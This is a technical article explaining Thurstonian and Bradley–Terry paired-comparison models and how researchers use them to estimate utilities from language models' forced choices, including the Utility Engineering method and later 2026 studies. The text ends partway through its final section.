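# Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models of language model choices

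## How repeated choices become utilities

Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models are statistical models that use choices between pairs of options to place every option on a single numerical scale. The wider the gap between two options, the more often the higher option is chosen. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes their use in rating chess players, wines and academic journals. Researchers now also apply them to language models. They ask a language model many times which of two outcomes it prefers, where an outcome is a short text describing a state of the world, a task or an item. They then fit one of the statistical models to the answers and call the resulting scale values utilities.

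*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses "prefers" to mean only that a model's choices look as if preference orderings had produced them. It makes no claim about the underlying mechanism, and the statistical models don't need a stronger meaning of the word. These models differ in how they treat noise. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome one score and assumes noise of the same size everywhere, while the Thurstonian model in its fuller form gives each outcome both a score and a variance.

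### From a prompt to a choice probability

Utilities are estimated from a model's answers to forced-choice prompts, which show two outcomes and require one of two letters in reply. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and the options might be "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse".

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again, because it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and software then draws one piece at random. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities; at temperature 1 it follows them exactly. The researcher therefore asks the same question repeatedly and counts how often the model picks each option. The researcher also repeats the question with the options swapped, because many language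 models have an order effect, which means they tend to pick the option in a given position regardless of its content.

Suppose the system picks the kayak over the horse 9 times out of 10 when the kayak is option A, and 5 times out of 10 when it is option B. Pooling the two orders gives 14 out of 20, so the estimated probability of choosing the kayak is 0.70. The pooled estimate hides the difference between the two orders, and a system that always answered "A" would get exactly 0.50.

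Twenty answers per pair is a realistic number, equal to ten samples in each order. Chawla and colleagues instead asked each language model about all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in four wordings and both orders, with random labels in place of fixed letters. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the forced-choice method to positions in educational theory.

### Random utility and the three formulas

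Turning a table of choice probabilities into utilities requires an assumption about how choices arise. In a random utility model, each outcome's utility has a random part. On each trial, the chooser draws one value for each of the two outcomes and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The chooser usually picks the outcome with the higher average utility, but not always, because the draws vary.

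The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed this model for human judgments in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He gave each stimulus its own spread, which he called the "discriminal dispersion". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players.

Thurstone took the random part to be normal. Write μx for the mean utility of outcome x and σx² for its variance. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chooser picks x whenever the difference comes out above zero, and the probability of that is

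P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. This is the free-variance Thurstonian model. Take two outcomes whose means differ by 1. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the better outcome wins 76% of trials. Raise the standard deviation of either outcome to 3 and the figure falls to 62%, although neither mean has moved.

The formula above assumes that the two draws are independent, which restricts the model by setting their correlation, ρ, to zero. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, give the general variance of the difference, which also contains the term −2ρσxσy.

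Thurstone's Case V simplifies further by giving every outcome the same variance:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / (σ√2))

This is the equal-variance Thurstonian model. The shared σ only sets the unit, so the analyst picks its value. Tsukida and Gupta set each variance to one half, which removes the √2; others set σ to 1 and keep it. Both conventions give the same choice probabilities, but their utility gaps differ by a factor of 1.41, so comparing numbers from two papers requires checking which convention each uses. The zero point is also arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius, so differences between utilities are meaningful but ratios are not. For example, an outcome at 2 is not twice as good as an outcome at 1.

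The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θx − θy)))

Here θ is the score of an outcome, and the gap θx − θy is the log-odds of choosing x, ln(P/(1 − P)). The model chooses the kayak with probability 0.70, so the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The equal-variance Thurstonian gap for the same pair, with σ = 1, is 0.74.

The Bradley–Terry model includes noise of a fixed size, although no σ appears in its formula. The formula can be derived by treating each utility as θ plus a draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If every outcome has the same Gumbel scale, the difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. With the scale set to 1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.81 score units for every pair.

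Hamilton and colleagues report a rationale for the two shapes that goes back to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. It treats a sensation as built from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, it tends to a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's formula. If it is their maximum, it tends under common conditions to a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley and Terry's. There is no obvious reason to favour either account for a language model, and the formulas can be used without choosing between them.

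With a single pair, the analyst can invert any of the shared-noise formulas and read off the gap, as with the kayak. With hundreds of outcomes the separate gaps will not add up exactly, and some will be infinite: a pair that splits 20–0 has log-odds without limit. The usual remedy is maximum likelihood. Write Cxy for the number of times the system picked x over y. Software then searches for the parameters that maximise

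Σ Cxy · log P(x over y)

summed over all ordered pairs, with the chosen formula in place of P. A 20–0 pair then does no harm by itself, since the other comparisons hold both outcomes in place. For the Bradley–Terry model the scores stay finite provided that, however one divides the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group has beaten some outcome in the other at least once.

### Two choices behind two names

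Choosing between a Thurstonian and a Bradley–Terry model involves two independent decisions. The analyst decides whether the link function, the curve that turns a difference in utility into a choice probability, is normal (probit) or logistic (logit), and whether all outcomes share one noise scale or each has its own. Either link function can be combined with either noise assumption, which gives four models.

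| | One noise scale for all outcomes | A noise scale for each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal link** | Equal-variance Thurstonian: Φ((μx − μy) / (σ√2)) | Free-variance Thurstonian: Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)) |
| **Logistic link** | Bradley–Terry: 1 / (1 + exp(−(θx − θy))) | Logistic with separate scales: 1 / (1 + exp(−(θx − θy) / √(sx² + sy²))) |

The names do not reliably match the cells of this table. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, use "Thurstone model" for the top left cell, with σ set to 1 throughout. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, use "Thurstone's model" for the top right cell. They describe it as the probit case and Bradley–Terry as the logistic case, but that distinction explains only half of the difference between the two formulas they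 print.

The model in the bottom right cell uses the logistic curve and divides each gap by a scale that depends on the two outcomes, with sx and sy corresponding to σx and σy in Thurstone's formula. Setting every s² to one half gives Bradley–Terry. The model is usable, but it does not follow from Gumbel noise as Bradley–Terry does, because the difference between two Gumbel draws with different scales is not logistic. To use separate scales here, an analyst must either write down the logistic curve directly or keep the Gumbel draws and compute the probability numerically. The difference between two normal draws is normal whatever their variances, which is a good practical reason to pair separate noise scales with the probit link.

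Giving each outcome its own variance doubles the number of free parameters. For n outcomes with shared noise, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts n − 1 free parameters, which is one score per outcome minus one because the zero point is arbitrary. Separate variances add n more, and fixing the unit removes one, so the total is 2n − 2. With 500 outcomes, the number rises from 499 to 998.

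The free-variance Thurstonian model differs from Bradley–Terry in two ways. It uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and it lets the variance differ between options. If one model fits better, we can't tell from that alone which difference is responsible. A cleaner test changes only one of them. Thurstone did this for human judgments in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, which compares Case III, where the dispersions can differ, with Case V, where they are equal, and offers a criterion for choosing between them.

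### How much the link matters

The diagonal comparison is less misleading than it might be, because the two curves are nearly the same. Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009), in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, found that the logistic curve closest to Φ has a slope of 1.702. The largest gap between Φ(z) and 1/(1 + exp(−1.702z)) is 0.0095, at z = ±0.57, so the choice probabilities from the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point.

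The same constant converts one set of utilities into the other. With σ = 1, the equal-variance model divides the gap by √2 before applying Φ, so the matching Bradley–Terry gap is 1.702/√2, or about 1.2, times the Thurstonian gap. This factor is a compromise, because the exact factor varies with the choice probability. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, gives the exact ratio of logistic to normal units at several probabilities: about 1.6 near an even split, 1.70 at 0.88 and 1.80 at 0.96. Dividing by √2 gives conversion factors of 1.13, 1.20 and 1.27. For the kayak, at 0.70, the factor is 1.14.

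Predicting a third comparison from two others shows where the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian curves diverge, without a matching constant. Suppose the system picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add, so odds multiply. Each step has odds of 1.5, so the odds of x over z are 2.25, a choice probability of 0.692. The equal-variance Thurstonian model adds distances on the normal scale and gives 0.694. If each step is 75%, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.91. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) defines one unit on the normal scale as the distance at which observers choose the better option 75% of the time, so two units correspond to 0.91. If each step is 95%, z is chosen over x on average once in 362 trials under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under the equal-variance model.

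The logistic distribution has longer tails than the normal, so the two models disagree more in relative terms when the gap between outcomes is large. At a log-odds gap of 6, Bradley–Terry gives the weaker outcome a chance of 1/(1 + e⁶), or one upset in about 400 trials. The matched normal curve puts the outcomes 6/1.702, or 3.53, standard deviations apart and gives one upset in about 4,700. The size of this discrepancy depends on how one matches the curves. Tsukida and Gupta match the variances instead, which implies a slope of 1.81 and raises the normal figure to about one in 2,100. The logistic model still predicts about five times as many upsets.

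Twenty answers per pair are too few to distinguish the logistic and normal models when one option is strongly preferred. At a log-odds gap of 6, the chance that the less-preferred option is chosen at least once in 20 trials is about 5% under the logistic curve and 0.4% under the matched normal one. Both models predict a 20–0 split, which is what the researcher will nearly always find. The researcher would need about 1,200 answers to one such pair before the logistic model predicted three choices of the less-preferred option and the normal model predicted 0.25.

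Pooling many lopsided pairs is an easier way to collect enough data, but some of the answers may be random. Chawla and colleagues assume that the system picks at random with probability α, which makes the chance of an upset at least α/2 however far apart the outcomes are. If α is 1%, upsets occur at least once in 200 trials on average, more often than either curve predicts at a gap of 6. An excess of upsets among lopsided pairs is then as likely to come from a few random answers as from a logistic tail.

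Hamilton and colleagues conclude from older comparisons that the fitted models "are usually very similar", so researchers can safely choose the link for convenience unless they want to interpret very rare choices. Convenience is not a safe basis for choosing between shared and separate noise scales, because that choice can change predicted choice probabilities by ten percentage points or more, as the drop from 76% to 62% showed.

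### Fitted variance and estimation uncertainty

The free-variance model fits a variance σ² for each outcome, which describes how flat that outcome's choice probabilities are across its opponents. It is not an error bar, because it doesn't measure estimation uncertainty, which is how imprecisely the data determine a parameter such as a mean, a variance or a Bradley–Terry score.

An invented example keeps them apart. Take five opponents with means −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let the horse and the kayak both have a mean of 0, but give the horse a standard deviation of 1 and the kayak a standard deviation of 4. The free-variance formula then gives these choice probabilities:

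| Opponent's mean | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (σ = 1) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Kayak (σ = 4) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The horse beats weak opponents and loses to strong ones. The kayak does a little of both against everything.

How precisely a researcher can estimate the kayak's σ depends on the number of answers collected. With 20 answers per pair, the observed share for the kayak against the weakest opponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so a result of 0.59 or 0.79 would not be surprising, and an estimate of σ based on such shares is rough. With 2,000 answers per pair, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the estimate becomes more precise, but the kayak's σ remains 4. More data make the researcher more certain that the kayak's choice probabilities are flat, without making them steeper. Conversely, after three answers per pair,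 the horse would have a small true variance but a very uncertain estimate of it.

With some language models, a researcher can read the probability of "A" directly from the output instead of sampling. This removes the sampling error for each pair, and the kayak still wins 69% of the time against the weakest opponent.

A plot that shows each outcome as a dot at μ with a bar of length σ is easy to mistake for a plot of estimates with confidence intervals. A reader who makes this mistake will conclude that the kayak needs more trials. The equal-variance and Bradley–Terry models have no separate variance for each outcome, but their scores are still uncertain. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* describes confidence intervals for Case V scale values as long elusive, and uses simulated comparison experiments to work out how large the error bars should be.

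## The case for a separate variance for each outcome

The argument for the free-variance Thurstonian model is that outcomes can differ in how consistently a language model ranks them, as well as in how highly. In the earlier example, the horse and the kayak differed only in consistency. The Bradley–Terry and equal-variance models have no parameter for that difference. Leaving out this parameter can distort estimates of the utilities as well as the noise, as a small example shows.

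### Two outcomes with the same mean

Suppose outcomes X and Y both have a mean of 1, but X has a standard deviation of 0.5 and Y has a standard deviation of 2. Each meets three opponents, which have means of −1, 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. The free-variance formula gives these choice probabilities:

| Opponent's mean | −1 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (μ = 1, σ = 0.5) | 99.8% | 92% | 8% |
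| Y (μ = 1, σ = 2) | 83% | 69% | 31% |

No choice of means and shared noise scale σ can reproduce both rows. Each choice probability corresponds to a value z for which Φ(z), the standard normal cumulative distribution function, equals that probability. In the equal-variance model, z is the gap between the two means divided by a constant, so replacing the weakest opponent with the strongest lowers z by the same amount for every outcome. But z falls by 4.24 for X (from 2.83 to −1.41) and by 1.46 for Y (from 0.97 to −0.49). Changing to a logistic link doesn't help, because the log-odds would also have to fall by the same amount for both outcomes, and they fall by 8.5 for X and 2.4 for Y.

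An equal-variance model cannot fit such data exactly. Suppose that most outcomes in the data set behave like X, which keeps the common σ at 0.5, and that the researcher has the same number of answers about Y against each of the three opponents. Maximum likelihood then places Y at 0.66 instead of 1. The fitted model predicts that Y wins 99%, 82% and 3% of its trials against them, but the true figures are 83%, 69% and 31%. It also predicts that X beats Y 69% of the time, although the two are evenly matched.

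Y unexpectedly loses to two weaker opponents but unexpectedly beats only one stronger opponent, and a model with one noise scale can account for this imbalance only by lowering Y's mean. If the opponents were spread evenly around 1, the upsets would cancel and the mean would stay the same. Even a researcher who cares only about the means therefore has a reason to fit separate variances.

### The fitting loop

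Mazeika and colleagues applied the free-variance model to 500 outcomes, which range from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Because a language model's answers can vary with the framing of a question and sometimes contain cycles, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, they record a probability for each pair instead of a single winner. They call an outcome's fitted mean and variance its "utility distribution". They consider the preferences coherent if the fitted utilities explain the choices well.

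The paper's main text reports results for 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and five proprietary ones, but the appendix lists 28 open-weight models. The proprietary models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The open-weight ones come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe systems several generations older than those of late 2026.

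For most experiments the researchers collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, at temperature 1. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers from each language model. The researchers instead chose the pairs in stages. Mazeika and colleagues give the default settings in the version of the paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference:

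1. Software draws a random regular graph, a network that links every outcome to the same number of others. The default is two links each, which makes 500 pairs, and the language model answers the prompts for each pair.
2. The software fits a mean and a variance for every outcome to these answers.
3. It then searches the pairs that the language model has not yet seen. It keeps a pair if the distance between the two fitted means is in the lowest 10% and the number of comparisons the two outcomes have already had is in the lowest 20%. If too few pairs qualify, it loosens both limits, and if there are still too few it adds pairs at random.
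4. The language model answers the prompts for up to 500 of the selected pairs, and the software refits every mean and variance to the enlarged data set.
5. The software repeats the selection and the refit until it has used up its budget. For 500 outcomes the total is 8,965 pairs, or about 7% of those possible.

The first fit estimates 1,000 parameters from only 500 pairs, so it is at most a rough guide to which outcomes lie close together. Later rounds improve it. Sampling favors close pairs because a researcher who already knows that the language model prefers $500,000 to a kayak learns little about the ranking by asking again. Mazeika and colleagues found that this selection gives higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of queries, although the pairs that help to order the means are not necessarily the ones that help to estimate σ.

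An optional last step adds "pseudolabels". If the fitted model predicts with enough confidence which outcome would win in a pair the language model was not asked about, the software treats that prediction as data and fits the model again. This requires no more queries, but it adds no new information about the language model and can only reinforce what the fit already implies.

Neither version of the paper explains how the fit sets the unit of utility or whether it places any limits on σ. Some rule is necessary, because the choices determine neither the zero point nor the unit. The rule does not affect the ranking of outcomes, but it matters when comparing an outcome's σ across language models, because the fits may use different units.

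### What the accuracy score can show

Mazeika and colleagues test each fit on randomly chosen pairs that they kept out of the fitting. In each pair, they count the option chosen more than half the time as the winner, and they measure how often the fitted utilities predict that winner. This accuracy is 92.0% for GPT-4o. Across the language models in the study, accuracy has a correlation of 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

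For comparison, the researchers fitted the same model to random answers, with "A" and "B" equally likely. Accuracy fell to 50.3%. They also report average confidence, the share of answers that go to the more popular option of a pair, which was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random answers. Chance alone produces the second figure, since 20 tosses of a fair coin split about 59 to 41 on average. The contrast supports their claim that a good fit over hundreds of outcomes is very unlikely to arise by chance, and that GPT-4o's choices follow something close to a single ranking.

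Separate variances can raise the accuracy score only indirectly, by improving the means. In the free-variance formula, x has more than a 50% chance of winning whenever μx is greater than μy, whatever the two variances are. In the earlier example, reducing Y's standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 would change every probability in Y's row but none of the predicted winners. The accuracy score therefore does not show that the ranking needs separate variances.

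To measure the direct benefit of separate variances, a researcher would fit the equal-variance model to the same choices and compare how well each model predicts the held-out probabilities themselves. Mazeika and colleagues report no equal-variance fit. Their accuracy figures are strong evidence that the outcomes share an order, but they don't show how much of the fit comes from the separate variances.

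### Predicting a mean and a variance from activations

If the mean and the variance are properties of an outcome, we should be able to predict both from the outcome's text alone. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with open-weight models. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights trained to predict some quantity.

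In this experiment the researchers gave the language model one outcome at a time and used the same pairwise choices as before to train probes that produce a mean and a variance from the model's activations. They then put the predicted means and variances into the Thurstonian formula and checked the resulting predictions against the language model's choices.

The probes did little better than guessing on small language models, but their accuracy rose with model size and layer depth. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model compared, the probes were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The result supports an assumption of every random utility model in this field, that an outcome's average utility stays the same from one comparison to the next.

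The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the variances than about the means, because it depends only on the order of the predicted means. A probe could score well even if its predicted variances were worthless. A more direct test would compare the probe's σ for an outcome with the flatness of that outcome's choice probabilities, or compare a probe that predicts both the mean and the variance with one that predicts only the mean. If the variance could be read from the activations, that would be good evidence that σ is a property of the outcome and not just a convenient way to absorb bad predictions.

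### Free utilities or a fitted curve

Many outcomes in these studies are quantities of the same thing, such as sums of money or numbers of lives saved. An analyst could build that knowledge into the fit by requiring utility to follow a curve, for instance a logarithm, so that each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount. Mazeika and colleagues do not do this. They first estimate a free mean and variance for each quantity, and only afterwards check whether the means lie on the curve

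U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for each good. When the average squared distance between the means and the curve exceeds 0.05, they drop that good from the analysis. They use the remaining curves to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another.

Defenders of fitting unrestricted utilities before looking for a curve say that these utilities fit the choices much better than a curve does. They also say that the free fit doesn't force utility to rise with the logarithm of the quantity, so when the means do lie close to a logarithmic curve, that is a finding about the language model rather than an assumption of the analyst. The first argument is weaker because a free fit contains every possible curve as a special case, so it can't do worse on the data used for fitting. Only a comparison on held-out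 pairs would show that its extra freedom is useful.

Defenders add that a curve for the means would simplify only half of the model. For ten sums of money, a free fit has ten means and ten variances, or 20 parameters. A logarithmic curve replaces the ten means with two constants but keeps the ten variances, leaving 12 parameters. It seems tidier to fit everything freely and look for curves later. An analyst could reply that σ can also follow a curve, or that all ten sums can share one σ.

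The main objection to free means is that the fit sometimes gives a smaller sum of money a higher utility than a larger one, even though the same language model will usually pick the larger sum when asked directly. If the fit sets the utility of $10 too high, it will also tend to overrate whatever the language model compared with $10. Critics therefore suggest a milder restriction than a logarithm. They would first check on a sample of pairs that the language model's choices don't favor less money over more, and then require only that a larger sum never has a lower utility than a smaller one.

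The reply is that the swapped sums have similar utilities, that some errors are normal when the data are noisy and cover only 7% of the pairs, and that the swaps largely disappear when the language model answers about every pair. This is plausible. If two sums truly differ by 0.1 in utility, and the fit estimates each mean independently with a standard error of 0.1, it will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. More data should reduce such errors, since they come from estimation uncertainty.

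Later evidence supports the reply, at least for numbers of lives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to choices about saving different numbers of people or animals. They checked whether utility rose with the number saved within each religion, species or nationality. Over 21 fits, the rank correlation between utility and number saved, which equals 1 when the order is perfect, averaged 0.9998 and never fell below 0.9979. Their data were also much denser, since a typical fit used about 9,100 answers comparing 136 to 168 outcomes. That covers between a third and a half of all pairs if each pair appeared once in each order.

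This exchange concerns the means and does not settle whether each outcome needs its own variance. The Bradley–Terry and equal-variance models also give every outcome an unrestricted score, so a researcher could accept every argument against imposing a curve and still use a single noise scale.

### What later studies do with the variances

Two studies from 2026 show how the method works in other hands. Both fit the Thurstonian model and draw their conclusions from the means.

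*How AI Systems Think About Education* studies GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. A panel of up to 23 experts agreed on 48 principles for the use of AI in teaching. The study turned each principle into three short scenarios in German: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. This gives 144 scenarios and 10,296 pairs. GPT-5.1 compared each pair ten times, five in each order, for 102,960 answers. Because the study covered every pair, it did not need to choose pairs adaptively, and each scenario was compared with all 143 others, including many that ranked far above or below it.

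The fitted utilities run from −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, to +6.62, for adapting material automatically to a learner's visual impairment. They correctly predict the winner in 92.79% of pairs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 92.0% for GPT-4o, because it covers all 10,296 pairs, including those used to fit the utilities. The study also sampled 10,000 sets of three scenarios and found cycles in only 22, whereas random answers would produce about 2,500.

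The study's model includes a standard deviation, σ, for every scenario, but its results include only the utilities, and readers can't convert these to choice probabilities without σ. The two highest scenarios have utilities of 6.62 and 5.17. If σ is 1 for both, GPT-5.1 should choose the higher one 85% of the time, but if σ is 3 for both, it should do so only 63% of the time. The range of the utilities, about 16 units, is also hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues describe their own utilities as lying roughly between −3 and 3, but the two fits may use different units, so the wider range doesn't show that GPT-5.1 has stronger preferences about education than older models have about money or asteroids.

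Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a high utility affects behaviour outside the choice task. They fitted utilities for seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, in each of four areas, which were religions, animal species, countries and political policies. All 28 fits passed their threshold of 0.85 for accuracy on held-out pairs, with a mean of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if its text won a competition. They took this outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

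The promise made no detectable difference. A panel of three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome in 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Text written under a direct instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. A fitted mean utility that predicts choices between two outcomes very well may therefore still fail to predict how hard a language model works for one of them, whichever noise model produced it.

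The study's choices also contain less information about noise than those of Mazeika and colleagues. Zhou and Ackerman collected them at temperature 0, which they describe as matching the original procedure, although the original used temperature 1. At temperature 0, a language model always gives its most probable answer, so its answer to a fixed prompt should not vary. Apart from unreadable answers, the choice share for a pair can then only be 0, one half or 1, and one half means that the answer changed with the order of the options. A σ fitted to such data can reflect order effects, or wins and losses that disagree with the overall ranking, but not variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

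Zhou and Ackerman rank outcomes by their fitted means and do not use the variances, which affects one of their checks. To rule out the possibility that the promised outcomes were too similar in value, they tested whether a larger gap in utility led to more wins for the high-utility text, and found no reliable trend. In the free-variance model, however, how strongly the language model prefers one outcome depends on both outcomes' variances as well as the gap between their means.

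## The case for one noise scale shared by all outcomes

Researchers who use only the fitted means, as Zhou and Ackerman do, could also get means from a Bradley–Terry or equal-variance Thurstonian model. A model with one shared noise scale is easier to fit and check. Its main drawback is with outcomes that a language model chooses erratically, because a single number must represent both how high such an outcome ranks and how consistently it does so.

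### A fit with a single peak

The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave, so it has no separate peaks and any search that keeps climbing reaches the same maximum. Fang and colleagues point out that the model is a form of logistic regression. Each outcome has a column in the data, with 1 if it is the first option in the pair, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it is absent. Standard statistical software can therefore fit the model. The log-likelihood of the equal-variance Thurstonian model is also concave, because the logarithm of Φ is concave.

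The log-likelihood is no longer concave when each outcome has its own variance. Suppose the mean of x exceeds the mean of y by 1, and the language model picks x. The log-probability of that answer is −0.17 if the difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of 1, −0.37 if it is 2 and −0.46 if it is 3. If the function were concave, the middle value would be at least −0.32, the average of the other two. Over thousands of answers, the log-likelihood can have several local peaks, and searches with different starting points may stop at different variances. This doesn't happen in every data set, but the researcher has to check.

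A shared noise scale also makes standard errors simpler. Each answer about a pair contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two scores, where p is the choice probability. An answer about an evenly split pair contributes 0.25, and one about a 99–1 pair contributes about 0.01. For an outcome that has been compared with many others, the standard error of its score is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from its comparisons, so 1,000 answers with an average contribution of 0.1 give a standard error of about 0.1.

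Textbook theory assumes a fixed number of parameters, but here every new outcome adds one. Fang and colleagues survey results that allow the number of parameters to grow. Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that the estimated scores are approximately normal when every outcome is compared with every other and the number of outcomes grows. Later proofs cover designs that compare only a small fraction of the pairs, and some extend to any model in which the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Such models include the equal-variance Thurstonian model but not the free-variance one.

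The usual intervals still need some caution, because the theory behind them assumes that pairs are chosen independently of the scores. Mazeika and colleagues instead choose pairs whose fitted means are close.

### The softmax argument

A more specific argument for the Bradley–Terry model comes from the way a language model produces a letter. Before each piece of text, the model computes a number called a logit for every possible continuation. Write a and b for the logits of "A" and "B", and T for the temperature. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities, and if we consider only the two letters it gives

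P(A) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/T))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve, with (a − b)/T in place of the gap between two scores. It requires no assumption about normal or Gumbel draws. The same temperature T divides the log-odds of every pair, so it acts as a common noise scale. Raising T from 1 to 2 reduces odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, which lowers a choice probability from 90% to 75%, whichever outcomes the prompt contains. If the prompt is fixed and the model immediately answers with a letter, the draw of that letter is the only random step.

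*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the probabilities already fit a Bradley–Terry model, changing the temperature rescales the scores but keeps their ranking. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) applies a softmax directly to expected utilities, with a single sensitivity parameter α that measures how closely an agent's choices conform to expected-utility maximization. Raising α has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

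The argument is weaker than it looks, because a − b need not be a difference between two utilities. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is a logistic function of its own log-odds, so a softmax can produce any set of choice probabilities in that range. Bradley–Terry also requires the log-odds for every pair to equal the difference between two scores, with one score per outcome. For 500 outcomes, 499 free numbers must account for 124,750 log-odds. The log-odds of A over C must therefore equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. A network could instead compute log-odds closer to zero for every pair that includes the kayak. The probabilities for those pairs would then be closer to 50%, as if the kayak's utility had a large variance, even though they came from a softmax.

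Qian and colleagues found that real probabilities often break the rule. When they used language models to judge machine-written text, they observed cyclic preferences and probabilities that changed with the order of the candidates. On some aspects of quality, discarding the probabilities and keeping only the winner of each pair improved an individual judge's ranking. The judges compared texts rather than outcomes, but their probabilities were computed with the same softmax.

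Pooling the two presentation orders causes a further departure. Suppose the score gap is 2 and an order effect adds 2 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts 2 in the other. The choice probabilities are then 98% and 50%, which average to 74%, but a gap of 2 should give 88%. An analyst who can read the token probabilities can recover the gap exactly by averaging the log-odds, 4 and 0. An analyst who has only sampled answers can add a position term to the regression. Neither remedy helps much when a model writes out its reasoning before giving the letter of its choice, because its overall choice probability is then an average of the softmax probabilities that follow many different reasoning texts.

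### Reasons for setting σ to 1

The usual stated reason for fixing the noise scale is that the scores have no natural unit. Wang and colleagues set σ to 1 for this reason. Qian and colleagues note that with a single judge, the scores can absorb any common scaling factor, so the value of the noise scale carries no information. They estimate a separate scale for each judge only when several judges rate the same items, because the ratios between the judges' noise scales do carry information.

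*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this for a Bradley–Terry model in which the noise scale depends on the prompt. Multiplying the scores and the noise scale for one prompt by the same positive number leaves all of that prompt's choice probabilities unchanged, so binary choices reveal only the score gap divided by the noise scale.

If all outcomes share one σ, it can be set to 1 because this only fixes the unit of the scale. The assumption that outcomes such as a kayak and a horse are equally noisy needs a separate justification. The best one available is that many data sets are too small to estimate hundreds of variances.

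Ignoring real differences in noise can also make estimates less precise. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) proves that when people compare items with different degrees of accuracy, a Thurstonian model with an accuracy parameter for each person estimates the item scores more precisely in large samples than one that gives everybody the same accuracy. Because the noise in that model varies by person rather than by item, and the result concerns large samples, it is not a reason for a researcher with twenty or thirty answers per outcome to add more parameters.

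### Where an erratic outcome ends up

Maximum likelihood sets the Bradley–Terry scores so that each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An outcome that wins about half of its comparisons with the other outcomes therefore gets a score in the middle of theirs. If the language model chooses erratically in comparisons involving a high-ranking outcome, that outcome's score moves down towards the middle.

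Suppose the kayak has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and meets five opponents with standard deviations of 1. The opponents' means run from −2 to 2, which correspond to Bradley–Terry scores from −2.4 to 2.4 under the conversion factor of 1.2. If we hold those scores fixed and fit only the kayak's, the result is this:

| Opponent's score | −2.4 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
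| Kayak's actual wins | 83% | 77% | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| Wins predicted by Bradley–Terry | 97% | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

The kayak's fitted score is 1.19. An outcome with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 would score about 2.4, so the kayak's extra noise roughly halves its score.

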